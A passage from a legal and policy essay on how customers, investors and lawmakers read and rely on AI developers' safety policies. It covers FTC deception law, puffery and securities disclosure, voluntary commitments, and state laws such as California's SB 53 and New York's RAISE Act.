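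Paying customers are in a different position because they have accepted terms of service. If those terms disclaim responsibility for harm, a customer may assume she has no claim, as people did in the health club experiment. Wilkinson-Ryan and Hoffman doubted that clicking "I agree" feels as binding as signing on paper, but hadn't tested this.

### The test for deceptive claims

Contract law protects a reader only if the company has made her a promise she can enforce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices, can act without such a promise. Its *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983) treats a claim, omission or practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material. A claim is material if it is likely to affect what people buy or how they use it. The FTC doesn't have to prove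 that the company intended to mislead anyone or that a particular customer relied on the claim.

The FTC judges the overall impression that a claim creates, including any qualifications. Those qualifications must be clear and prominent enough for reasonable consumers to notice and understand. Accurate details in small print may not correct a misleading headline, because many reasonable people read only the headline. If a claim has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the company is responsible for the false one. A claim can be deceptive even if it misleads only a significant minority of reasonable consumers.

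This is much more generous to people who don't read than contract law's duty to read, and more generous than the participants in the credit card study were to the man who missed the fee. But the FTC protects people as consumers, not as citizens worried about a catastrophe, and only the agency can bring a case under the federal statute. Many states have similar laws that let consumers sue.

### One safety claim under the test

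Suppose that in May 2025 Anthropic had put the opening sentence of its policy, the public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, on a page selling Claude subscriptions. Suppose also that the page had linked to the policy but hadn't mentioned the footnoted exception for when competitors have weaker safeguards, or Anthropic's power to revise the commitment.

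The case for calling this deceptive starts with the sentence's firm wording. A customer could reasonably take it to mean Anthropic would stop if its safeguards weren't ready, whatever its competitors did. That was false from the beginning, because there was an exception in a footnote to a document that hardly any customer would open. Karnofsky's admission that readers could easily take the policy as binding would support the complaint. The FTC also generally presumes that an express claim is material, on the theory that a company wouldn't advertise something it thought customers didn't care about.

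Anthropic's best reply would be that the sentence accurately described a policy it had adopted and was following. A later change of mind doesn't make an honest statement of a company's plans false, and Anthropic announced the change before it would have had to pause. It could add that reasonable people know companies revise their policies, and that few choose a chatbot because of what its developer would do about catastrophic risks. The polls help Anthropic, because people who put little trust in AI companies are less likely to take such a sentence at face value. But the polls covered the general public, and the FTC would look at the people the page was aimed at. Customers who pay for Claude partly because of Anthropic's reputation for safety may be more trusting.

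The argument about changing plans is strong, but it answers only the part of the complaint about the power to revise. It does not address the exception, which limited the commitment from the day Anthropic published the sentence. The complaint would be considerably weaker against the policy itself, where the exception was at least in the same document and many of the readers were specialists. For the sales page, it would probably be hardest to establish that the claim affected anyone's decision to subscribe.

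A survey could help settle what customers understood and whether they cared. Researchers could randomly assign potential customers to see the sentence alone, the sentence with the footnote, or the sentence followed by an equally prominent statement that Anthropic might proceed if a competitor did. They could then ask what Anthropic had said it would do in that situation, whether the law would let it do otherwise, and whether the answer would affect their choice of chatbot. Asking about the company's words separately from the law would avoid the ambiguity in Kim's disclaimer question.

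## Investors as readers: disclaimers, puffery and company filings

Someone who buys shares in an AI developer has more reason than a chatbot customer to study what the company publishes, and securities law requires the company to disclose its risks. These warnings protect investors only if they change what investors do. Much of the evidence on whether they do comes from studies of advertisements for mutual funds, which pool investors' money to buy stocks and bonds.

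### Warnings in mutual fund advertisements

Fund companies advertise their best past returns because these attract investors, although high returns are mostly luck and generally don't last. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires the companies to warn investors in these advertisements that past performance does not guarantee future results and that they may lose money.

Mercer, Palmiter and Taha (2010), in *Worthless Warnings?*, tested whether the warning works. They showed people advertisements for funds that had outperformed others, then asked how likely they were to invest and what returns they expected. Some advertisements had no warning, and the rest displayed one with varying prominence. CBS News reported that people who saw the standard warning were just as likely to invest, and expected the same returns, as people who saw none. A stronger version advised readers not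 to expect the returns to continue. It said that funds that beat their peers generally don't keep doing so, and that strong performance is "often a matter of chance". Mercer and colleagues concluded that this wording would be much more effective.

Unlike Kim's disclaimer question, this experiment included a control group that saw no warning. The result suggests why a reader can accept a warning and still disregard it. Past performance could be an excellent guide to the future without guaranteeing anything, so the standard wording doesn't contradict what investors already believe. Similarly, the at-will clause in Kim's survey didn't contradict what workers believed about the law.

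Johnson, Tellis and VanBergen (2021), in *Fooled by Success*, similarly concluded from seven experiments that investors understood the SEC's warning but still believed that a successful fund would keep succeeding.

Newall and Parker, in *Improved Mutual Fund Investment Choice Architecture*, looked for a warning short enough to replace the standard one. They asked 1,003 Americans to choose one of four funds with similar strategies. The fund with the highest past returns (8% a year) charged the highest fee (2%), and the fund with the lowest past returns (2%) charged the lowest fee (0.5%). Past returns don't predict future returns, but fees reliably reduce them, so the cheapest fund was the best choice. Each person saw one of four warnings.

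| Gist of the warning | Chose the best past returns | Chose the lowest fee |
|---|---|---|
| Past performance doesn't guarantee future results | 43.1% | 12.3% |
| Investments rise and fall, but fees are a permanent loss | 38.0% | 14.7% |
| Fees are the most important factor in performance | 32.7% | 17.9% |
| Some people go by past performance, but low-fee funds do best | 28.4% | 20.7% |

The last warning worked significantly better than the others, perhaps because it named the mistake as well as the right answer. Even so, nearly four-fifths of its readers did not choose the cheapest fund. The stakes were tiny, with a bonus of at most ten cents, but Newall and Parker cite an earlier study in which Harvard staff who could gain or lose up to $94 also chased past returns.

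Financial knowledge was little help. Newall and Parker found that financially literate participants were more likely to chase past returns. Weiss-Cohen, Newall and Ayton report in *Resisting the Lure of Past Performance* that the standard warning helped neither 400 experienced investors nor 596 people who didn't invest. *Jargon in Consumer Information*, a paper on the SEC's website, acknowledges that the wording can be ineffective. Palmiter and Taha (2012) argue in *Mutual Fund Performance Advertising* that the SEC should at least require a stronger warning, and should consider banning advertisements of past returns.

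Investors can also overlook something they already know. *Selling the Outlier* (Taha, 2015) describes experiments by Koehler and Mercer in which business students and expert investors saw an advertisement for two successful funds. Participants were much less impressed if the advertisement disclosed that these were two of the company's 30 funds. Those who didn't see this disclosure apparently hadn't considered that the company would advertise only its successes, since they hadn't assumed that it ran fewer funds. But the disclosure made no significant difference to participants with below-average statistical reasoning, who presumably needed someone to explain what it implied.

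### The reasonable investor and the puffery defense

Rule 10b-5, the main federal rule against securities fraud, forbids untrue or misleading statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling securities. An investor who sues must also prove that the company acted with intent or something close to it, that she justifiably relied on the statement, and that it caused her loss.

A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The Supreme Court also asks whether the fact would have significantly altered the "total mix" of available information. The test is objective, like the one in contract law, so one particular reader's view doesn't determine whether a fact is material.

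Courts have never agreed on who the reasonable investor is. Osovsky (2016), in *Puffery on the Market*, reports that judges have described this investor as anything from sophisticated to naive. In practice, judges tend to expect a lot of investors, and have assumed that they can work out a company's bottom line from scattered figures, spread their money over several investments, and know about general economic conditions.

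Puffery is a statement so vague or optimistic that courts think no reasonable investor would rely on it. In *Eisenstadt v. Centel* (1997), a company auctioning itself announced that the process was going "very smoothly", though few bidders were interested. The company eventually sold for much less than shareholders had hoped. The appeals court ruled for the company, reasoning that everybody knows sellers look on the bright side.

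A jury normally decides whether a statement is material. But if a judge decides that the statement is puffery, the legal claim can end before trial. The puffery defense therefore depends heavily on whether judges are right about what investors ignore. Osovsky read 233 federal decisions from 2009 to 2013 and found that courts used the defense increasingly often but gave little reason for assuming that investors don't rely on such statements. The SEC has rejected the defense in its own enforcement cases.

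### Whether investors really ignore vague optimism

Padfield (2008), in *Is Puffery Material to Investors?*, surveyed 202 people, mostly law and business students. He counted 45 of them as investors because they had at some point personally decided to buy a particular company's stock or bonds. Respondents read about four companies based on real cases and judged whether five statements would be important in deciding whether to buy shares. Appeals courts had treated all five statements as immaterial.

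| Statement | Investors who called it important |
|---|---|
| The company's market should grow by 10% to 30% a year | 84% |
| Demand for a key product "is exceeding our expectations" | 62% |
| A merger is moving "faster than we thought it would" | 53% |
| The company believes earnings can keep growing faster than sales | 47% |
| "We feel very, very good about the robust growth we're experiencing" | 33% |

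Padfield concludes that judges predict investors' reactions badly. His comparison assumes that a judge who calls a statement puffery is predicting that no investor would care about it. The judge might instead think that some investors would care, but unreasonably. The survey also had no obviously trivial statement for comparison, as Padfield acknowledges, so some respondents might have called any statement important. Asking people whether a particular sentence matters also encourages them to say it does.

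Osovsky avoided this problem by measuring how people invested imaginary money. In a web survey, 465 investors each divided an imaginary $10,000 among four companies after reading short announcements based on court cases. Osovsky randomly assigned the investors to groups. In the two groups that matter most, each person read puffery from two companies and neutral statements from the other two, and the companies that used puffery in one group made neutral statements in the other.

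| Company | What the puffery was about | Average investment with puffery | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | Talent and expertise gained in a merger | $2,205 | $2,538 |
| Plastic recycling | Interest from famous investors | $2,974 | $2,240 |
| Mortgages | Ethics, integrity and internal controls | $1,556 | $1,407 |
| Medical devices | Strong markets and leadership | $3,666 | $3,413 |

Only the difference for the recycling company was statistically significant. The company had claimed that Warren Buffett, Bill Gates and Goldman Sachs were among the interested investors, and that Bill Clinton had agreed to become affiliated with it. A court had called these claims puffery, but Osovsky points out that they sound like statements of fact. Osovsky concludes that courts are mostly right about puffery but should take more care with claims of this kind.

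The mortgage company's claims about its ethics are the closest to an AI developer's general assurances about safety. They attracted an extra $149, which could easily be chance, but the experiment was too small to rule out a sizable effect. Based on the margins of error that Osovsky reports, the true difference could be anywhere from about $230 less to about $530 more. Mortgages may also have been a poor subject for testing trust, since many participants would have remembered the mortgage crisis.

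Osovsky's conclusion that strong puffery affects sophisticated investors less is also weakly supported. People who considered themselves capable of judging an investment gave the recycling company $598 more when they saw its puffery, while the others gave it $806 more. Only the second increase was statistically significant by the usual standard, but the difference between the two increases is small for groups of this size.

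Share prices offer another kind of evidence. IR Impact's *IR papers* (2023) describes a study of large American companies' letters to shareholders. When an ethics violation came to light, investors reacted up to four times more negatively if the company had previously claimed to be virtuous. They may have believed the claims, or they may have expected a company that boasts about its values to lose more customers when it is caught. The reaction therefore doesn't prove that anyone had paid more for the shares because of the claims.

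### Forecasts and cautionary language

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gave companies separate protection for statements about the future. In a private lawsuit, a company is generally not liable for a forecast or plan if it identified the statement as forward-looking and accompanied it with meaningful cautionary language naming important factors that could make the outcome different. Even without that language, the investor must prove that whoever made the statement actually knew it was false.

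This protection doesn't cover statements about the present or past. An AI developer that announces it will test its next model for dangerous capabilities is describing a plan, but if it falsely says it has already tested the model, warnings about the future won't excuse the statement.

As Congress wrote it, the protection also excludes initial public offerings (IPOs), in which a company first sells shares to the public. A company going public has to rely on "bespeaks caution", an older doctrine developed by judges. It allows a court to find that specific warnings made an optimistic forecast immaterial.

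General warnings had little effect in the experiments on fund advertisements, which supports the legal requirement that cautionary language be meaningful. The experiments also suggest that courts may expect too much even of specific warnings. Taha describes a test conducted for the FTC, using a weight-loss advertisement in which customers claimed to have lost 24 to 36 pounds. Without a disclosure, 67% of viewers thought new users would lose at least 20 pounds on average. When the advertisement stated that the average user lost about 10 pounds in three months, 46% still thought so.

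### Claims about ethics and compliance

Two decisions by the federal appeals court in New York show where claims about good conduct stop being puffery. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), a health insurer had published a code of ethics stressing integrity and compliance with the law, and its annual reports said it had policies and procedures for complying with the applicable rules. Shareholders sued after Medicare regulators penalized the company for serious failures. The court thought the code was too generic for anyone to rely on. It also noted that Cigna had surrounded the statement in its annual reports with warnings that the rules were complex and uncertain, which suggested caution rather than confidence.

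The same court had ruled for shareholders in *Meyer v. JinkoSolar* (2014). JinkoSolar, a Chinese solar panel maker, had described its pollution-control equipment and round-the-clock monitoring teams in its prospectus. Shareholders alleged that these measures were already failing to prevent serious pollution. The court let the case proceed even though the company hadn't promised perfect compliance, because a reasonable investor could take the description to mean that the measures were working fairly well.

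Cigna had expressed an ideal, while JinkoSolar had described specific precautions without disclosing that they were failing. AI safety policies contain both kinds of language. Todd (2026), writing about companies' environmental and social claims, proposes that judges dismiss hyperbole as puffery and protect forecasts that come with enough cautionary language. Juries would decide whether other statements in voluntary documents, such as corporate codes and sustainability reports, are material. Under that approach, a shareholder's claim based on an AI safety policy would be more likely to reach a jury than under the reasoning in *Cigna*.

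A warning that something may happen can mislead if it has already happened. In 2018 Alphabet, Google's parent company, told investors that the risks it had previously described had not materially changed, although Google had discovered a flaw in its social network that exposed users' private data. In 2021 a federal appeals court in California allowed shareholders to sue over this. An AI developer that warns that its models "may" behave dangerously has the same reason to disclose cases where they already have.

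### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic (2026) announced in June that it had confidentially submitted a draft IPO registration statement, known as an S-1, to the SEC. It made the document public in October. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the risk section has 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

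Readers disagree about how candid this is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and plays down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about the risks to people other than investors.

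A risk section lists things that could make the shares lose value. A company has a strong legal incentive to make the list long, because buyers can sue over a material untruth in a registration statement without proving that the company meant to deceive them. A developer, by contrast, publishes a safety policy partly to reassure people, so someone who read only the policy might come away more confident than someone who read only the S-1, even if every sentence in both was accurate.

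The S-1 and Anthropic's policy seem consistent on slowing down development. Mowshowitz takes the S-1 to mean that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will slow its development only if the rest of the industry does too. That condition matches the hedges in the policy.

The S-1 also contains information that should affect how much weight a reader gives the policy. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's core business plan as using AI to improve AI, and reports the company's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. The policy's research threshold covers the same capability. A company can pursue a capability and guard against its dangers at the same time, but an investor who reads both documents will see that the policy's hedged commitments are likely to come under strong commercial pressure.

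According to Mowshowitz, the founders will largely run Anthropic through a special class of shares, and they and the employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. That makes the Trust a weaker check on the company's risk reports than someone who had read only the policy might think.

Suppose an investor buys Anthropic shares after the offering and loses money when a serious safety failure comes to light. If she had relied on a general statement that the company takes safety seriously, a court would probably call it puffery. If she had relied on Anthropic's plan to publish regular risk reports, and the company later dropped the plan, she would have to show that it never meant to carry it out, and it would count against her that Anthropic had openly reserved the right to revise it. She would have a much better case if Anthropic had said that particular filters were blocking requests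 for help with weapons when it knew they weren't, because the right to revise a policy has no bearing on whether a description of current safeguards is true.

### Whether investors have the workers' excuse

Few of Kim's workers had any practical way to check their belief about the law, but a pension fund or bank that overlooks a hedge in an AI safety policy could have paid a lawyer to read the document and questioned the company's managers. Anthropic had already raised $141 billion, by Mowshowitz's figures, and investors who supply money on that scale can usually negotiate terms as well, which none of the workers in Kim's vignettes could do.

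Expertise alone is a weaker reason to expect more of professionals, because it did little to protect people in the fund experiments. But those participants made quick individual choices about a single advertisement. An institution that has weeks and a team to review a large investment has reason to know what the documents mean, even if its staff are as prone to wishful thinking as anyone else.

Professional investors have a better excuse for missing a factual problem than for misreading the wording. They can't easily find out whether a developer ran its tests properly or whether its safeguards work, and Anthropic withholds some of the relevant information from the public versions of its reports. The Supreme Court has observed that directors usually know far more about a company than its shareholders do. A professional investor can therefore reasonably rely on a specific statement about existing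 safeguards, but has little excuse for treating a revisable plan as a guarantee.

Retail investors, who buy shares with their own savings, are closer to Kim's workers. Palmiter and Taha's *Mutual Fund Investors* says that many fund customers know little, although the industry portrays them as informed and sophisticated. Reading the risk section of Anthropic's S-1 alone would take about five hours at an ordinary speed. Yet the law holds retail investors to much the same standard as professionals, because it uses one hypothetical "reasonable investor" for both.

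Schwartz and Wilde argue that a few informed buyers can protect the rest. This protects retail investors better than workers, because everyone buys the same share at about the same price. If professionals notice that a safety commitment is weak and think this will cost the company money, they will pay less for its shares, and a retail investor who has read nothing gets the lower price too.

But the share price reflects only the harm that investors expect to bear. Shareholders can lose no more than they invested, while a catastrophe could do other people far more damage than the company is worth. So even if investors understood every hedge in a safety policy and paid a fair price for the shares, the public could be just as exposed as before. Chakravorti proposes requiring AI companies to publish a second prospectus that covers the risks to everyone else.

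## Policymakers as readers: from voluntary promises to legal duties

Only a government could require the second prospectus that Chakravorti proposes. Legislators and officials are the only readers of AI safety policies who can turn a promise into a legal duty. They can also rely on the promise as it stands. A government might put off a law because companies seem to be managing the risks, base a law on policies that companies have already written, or cite a promise against a company that seems to have broken it. Documents show lawmakers doing the last two, but it is harder to establish that a promise has delayed a law.

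### Promises made to governments

In 2023 the Biden administration persuaded leading AI developers to make voluntary safety commitments. The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* describes a second round, in which Adobe, IBM, Nvidia and five other companies made promises similar to those of Meta, Google and OpenAI. Google and other developers made further commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

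Two hedges in the Seoul commitments became important later. Companies promised to be open about their safety work, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial information to a degree "disproportionate to the societal benefit". They would then give the details to their home government, according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025). They also promised to explain "how, if at all," governments, academics and others took part in assessing their models' risks, so a company that involved none of them could keep the promise by saying so.

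Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published the first safety report on it almost a month later. On August 29, the campaign group PauseAI published an open letter, *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), in which 63 British parliamentarians called on Google DeepMind to honor its commitments. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reported the accusation that the company had violated its safety pledges. Google DeepMind replied that it was meeting its public commitments, including those it made in Seoul. It also confirmed to Time magazine that the UK AI Security Institute had no access to the model before its release.

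In its background notes, PauseAI accuses Google of violating the spirit of one commitment by publishing late and leaving out external testing, and of explicitly violating another by not stating whether governments were involved, even when reporters asked. The distinction is fair. A promise to report publicly, with no deadline, doesn't clearly forbid a month's delay. Under the second commitment, the words "if at all" would have let Google answer that no government had tested the model, but it still had to answer. In late April Google added a reference to "third party external testers" without naming them, and it's debatable whether that counts as an explanation.

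The parliamentarians could embarrass Google but could not threaten it with a penalty. Lord Browne, who signed their letter, warned of a dangerous race if leading companies "treat these commitments as optional", though the law did not require companies to keep them. The letter is closer to public pressure than to negotiation, in which a government would offer something in return.

### Self-regulation in place of a statute

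On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of protection that the companies agreed to: internal controls on each company's models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that oversees the rest. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements but leaves open the possibility of eventually putting the measures into law. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves.

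Readers of the accord need to separate moral from legal obligations, as Schmedemann's students did. By Trump's description, the six companies owe the public these controls, but nobody could sue under the accord if the companies failed to provide them.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, says the accord makes self-regulation Washington's formal response to a series of safety failures. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Someone who shares Sacks's view would see the accord as a reason not to legislate, while Amodei sees it as a first step toward legislation.

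This is the best evidence that a government has accepted promises when it might have made rules. It doesn't prove that the promises delayed a law, because Trump had already resisted calls for regulation and might have kept resisting without the promises. A legislator who dropped support for a bill because of the accord would be stronger evidence, but neither Mascellino nor Basu reports one.

### What California requires

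In the findings at the start of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), California's legislature stated that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" the publication of safety frameworks as an industry best practice. It added that not all developers were reporting consistently or fully enough to protect the public. The legislature therefore relied on the voluntary policies as a model for what it could require, but concluded that they had to become mandatory.

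The main duties apply to companies that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Such a company must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects. These include the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the safeguards those thresholds trigger, the use of outside assessors, and the risks of using its models inside the company. A catastrophic risk is a risk of materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

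Because the company only has to describe its approach, SB 53 sets no general limit on how much risk the company may take, but it is more exact about reporting. A large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results on or before the day it releases a new model, and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. PauseAI accused Google of publishing a month late and leaving out external testing. A large developer that did the same now would be breaking California law.

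Suppose a developer states in its framework that it will not release a model until two outside laboratories have tested the filters that block requests for help with weapons. The duty to comply would apply differently depending on what the developer did next.

| What the developer does | Likely position under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Releases the model after only one laboratory has tested the filters | Violates the duty to comply with its own framework |
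| Does the same, but announces that two laboratories tested them | Also makes a false statement about its compliance |
| Changes "two" to "one" in the framework, then releases the model | Complies, if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days |
| Wrote from the start that it "aims to" use two laboratories, and uses one | Probably complies, if it made a real attempt |

The state's attorney general enforces the law, and each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025), which calls this maximum high and likely to encourage compliance. But for a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is less than 0.2% of that revenue. The maximum was $10 million before legislators amended the bill, according to an analysis published by the California Legislature. The penalty may still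 matter if a company commits many violations, or if it loses customers because of a public finding that it broke its word.

The ban on false statements reaches further than the duty to comply, because it covers any materially false or misleading statement a developer makes about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. It applies even if no one has bought anything, so it can protect the citizens whom the FTC's test for deceptive advertising leaves out. However, it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, so a developer that honestly and reasonably overestimated its safeguards would not be liable.

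### How much freedom the developer keeps

Under SB 53, a developer may weaken its framework at any time. It has up to 30 days after a material change to publish the new version, so the public may spend a month reading a policy the company has already replaced. Anthropic's promise to publish changes by the day they take effect is stricter, and so are most states' notice rules for handbooks.

In February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic withdrew its broad commitment to pause. If its Responsible Scaling Policy was the framework that the statute required, the law obliged Anthropic to publish and justify the change, but not to keep the commitment.

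A developer may also have a separate framework for legal compliance, as OpenAI does. If OpenAI relies only on that document to satisfy California's SB 53, a promise that appears only in its Preparedness Framework would be much harder to enforce, though the state could still act if OpenAI made a misleading statement about the promise. Someone who has heard that California makes developers follow their frameworks could assume that the law covers every promise in the Preparedness Framework.

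When handbook promises became enforceable, employers added disclaimers. Penalizing developers for breaking their own frameworks gives developers a similar reason to promise less. SB 53 partly limits this, because a large developer has to address all ten subjects and presumably can't escape the statute by calling its framework non-binding. But it can still write "may" and "aims to". The timing of Anthropic's February revision would fit this incentive, although Karnofsky gave other reasons for the revision.

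Outsiders will have trouble judging how well the law works. Starting January 1, 2027, California's emergency services office must publish an annual report on safety incidents, but the report will contain only anonymized, aggregated information. Developers also send the office summaries of the risks from using their models internally, but those summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

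### New York's version

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is law but does not take effect until January 1, 2027. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. She signed on the understanding that legislators would amend it. She objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. She signed the amended version on March 27, 2026.

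New York's amended RAISE Act closely follows California's law, with a few important differences, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Davis Polk's *New York joins California* explains that large developers must implement, publish and adhere to a framework. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation, the same as in California.

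Aligning New York's bill with California's was an odd way to address a lack of specificity, since in California each developer supplies most of the specifics itself. But Davis Wright Tremaine notes that New York's Department of Financial Services will have broad power to make rules as well as to enforce the act. The department might use that power to require developers to define terms they would rather leave vague.

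### Whether Washington will override the states

On December 11, 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they considered obstacles to a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). An executive order can't repeal a state's statute, so the administration would need a court to strike the law down or Congress to override it with federal law.

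In June 2026 two members of Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed a draft bill that would preempt state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In September, Stan reported that Senate negotiators also wanted to override state laws, but would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). By November 30 federal legislation had largely stalled (Stanton, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, 2026). Stanton expects that this could change in January, when Democrats take control of both houses, though they may still face opposition from the White House.

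Federal preemption could end a developer's legal duty to follow its safety policy, even if the policy's text stayed the same. A Californian who believed in 2026 that a large developer had to follow its published framework would have been right. If Congress overrode SB 53 without imposing a similar duty, that belief would become false. She would have no reason to notice unless she followed federal legislation, just as a worker who moves from Montana to Missouri gets no warning that employers there don't need a good reason to fire her.

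### A voluntary framework that was hard to refuse

Trump's executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would let the federal government examine the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. Yet on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which didn't return until July 1. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that this is a licensing system in practice.

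In this case the government published the disclaimer, and a company that took it literally would have underestimated the government's power. A member of the public who assumed that Washington must approve powerful models would have been wrong about the order but closer to the truth about what happened. As in Estlund's realist reading of workers' beliefs, people can misunderstand the law and still predict conduct fairly well. But such predictions are reliable only while the practice continues, and the administration can stop intervening at any time. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

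Amodei wanted the testing to be compulsory. In June he argued that Trump's order should go further and require tests for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In November, Amodei set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the companies, speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and broader measures to pace development. The government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

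Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was trying to shape the rules for its own benefit.

A leaked draft bill gives some reason to check a company's legislative proposals as carefully as its promises. In October Politico published a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than Obernolte and Trahan's bill and argued that it might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft turned the company's published policy ideas into a bill because officials had asked what that would look like, and that it left out some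 of what Anthropic wanted, partly because the ideas about pacing were so new. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepts that companies circulate compromises but thinks this one was a bad starting point for bargaining. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic promised to revise the draft.

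Cimino's explanation is plausible, and Amodei's November principles are much more demanding than what Hashim describes. But a legislator who had read only Anthropic's essays could have misjudged what the company was asking Congress to enact.

### Whether lawmakers have an excuse

A worker who dislikes an at-will clause can usually only take the job or refuse it, but a legislature that reads "aims to" in a safety policy can write "shall" in a statute. Legislatures also employ lawyers who know the difference, so on this view lawmakers have very little excuse for treating a revisable promise as lasting protection.

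Waiting is riskier because laws take time to pass and take effect. SB 53 took effect almost a year after it was introduced in January 2025, and the RAISE Act will take effect about eighteen months after it first passed. A new version of Anthropic's policy can take effect the day it is published. A legislature that waits for developers to withdraw their promises before it acts may therefore leave the public with neither a promise nor a law for a year or more. If the promises persuaded it to wait, developers would have gained as Estlund's employers do, by enjoying others' trust while keeping the power to disappoint it.

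The opposing view is that lawmakers depend on developers for much of what they know. Developers design and run many of the tests that determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, and they can redact the results. They also publish their policies partly to influence lawmakers. Amodei writes that sharing detailed risk analyses with the public should improve oversight, and he presents Anthropic's voluntary measures as "a demonstration of our belief" in the principles he wants Congress to adopt. Developers who invite lawmakers to act on their policies have weak grounds to object when lawmakers do so.

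This is a reasonable defense of a legislator who believed a specific factual statement, such as that a filter had passed its tests, but a weaker one of a legislator who overlooked a hedge, because the hedge is in the text. It also gets weaker with time, since a legislature can order companies to disclose what it needs to know. California's legislators considered making developers publish risk assessments for models they use internally, then amended the bill so that developers would only have to give the state confidential summaries. They may have had good reasons, such as protecting trade secrets or security, but they can't blame the public's lack of information entirely on the developers.

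Reliance on a promise is also easier to excuse in policymakers with limited power to act than in a government with the votes to pass a law. The British parliamentarians who wrote to Google could not themselves rewrite the Seoul commitments, and Congress may override whatever state legislators enact.

There is also a reasonable argument for building on developers' own policies, as California did. Anthropic has repeatedly had trouble defining its own research threshold, and a legislature that had written an early version into law might now be enforcing a bad test. Letting developers write and revise their frameworks avoids this problem, but lawmakers can do that without letting them announce a change up to 30 days after making it. A rule requiring notice before a developer weakens a commitment, like the one most states apply to handbooks, would give regulators time to respond and still leave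 the company free to revise its policy.
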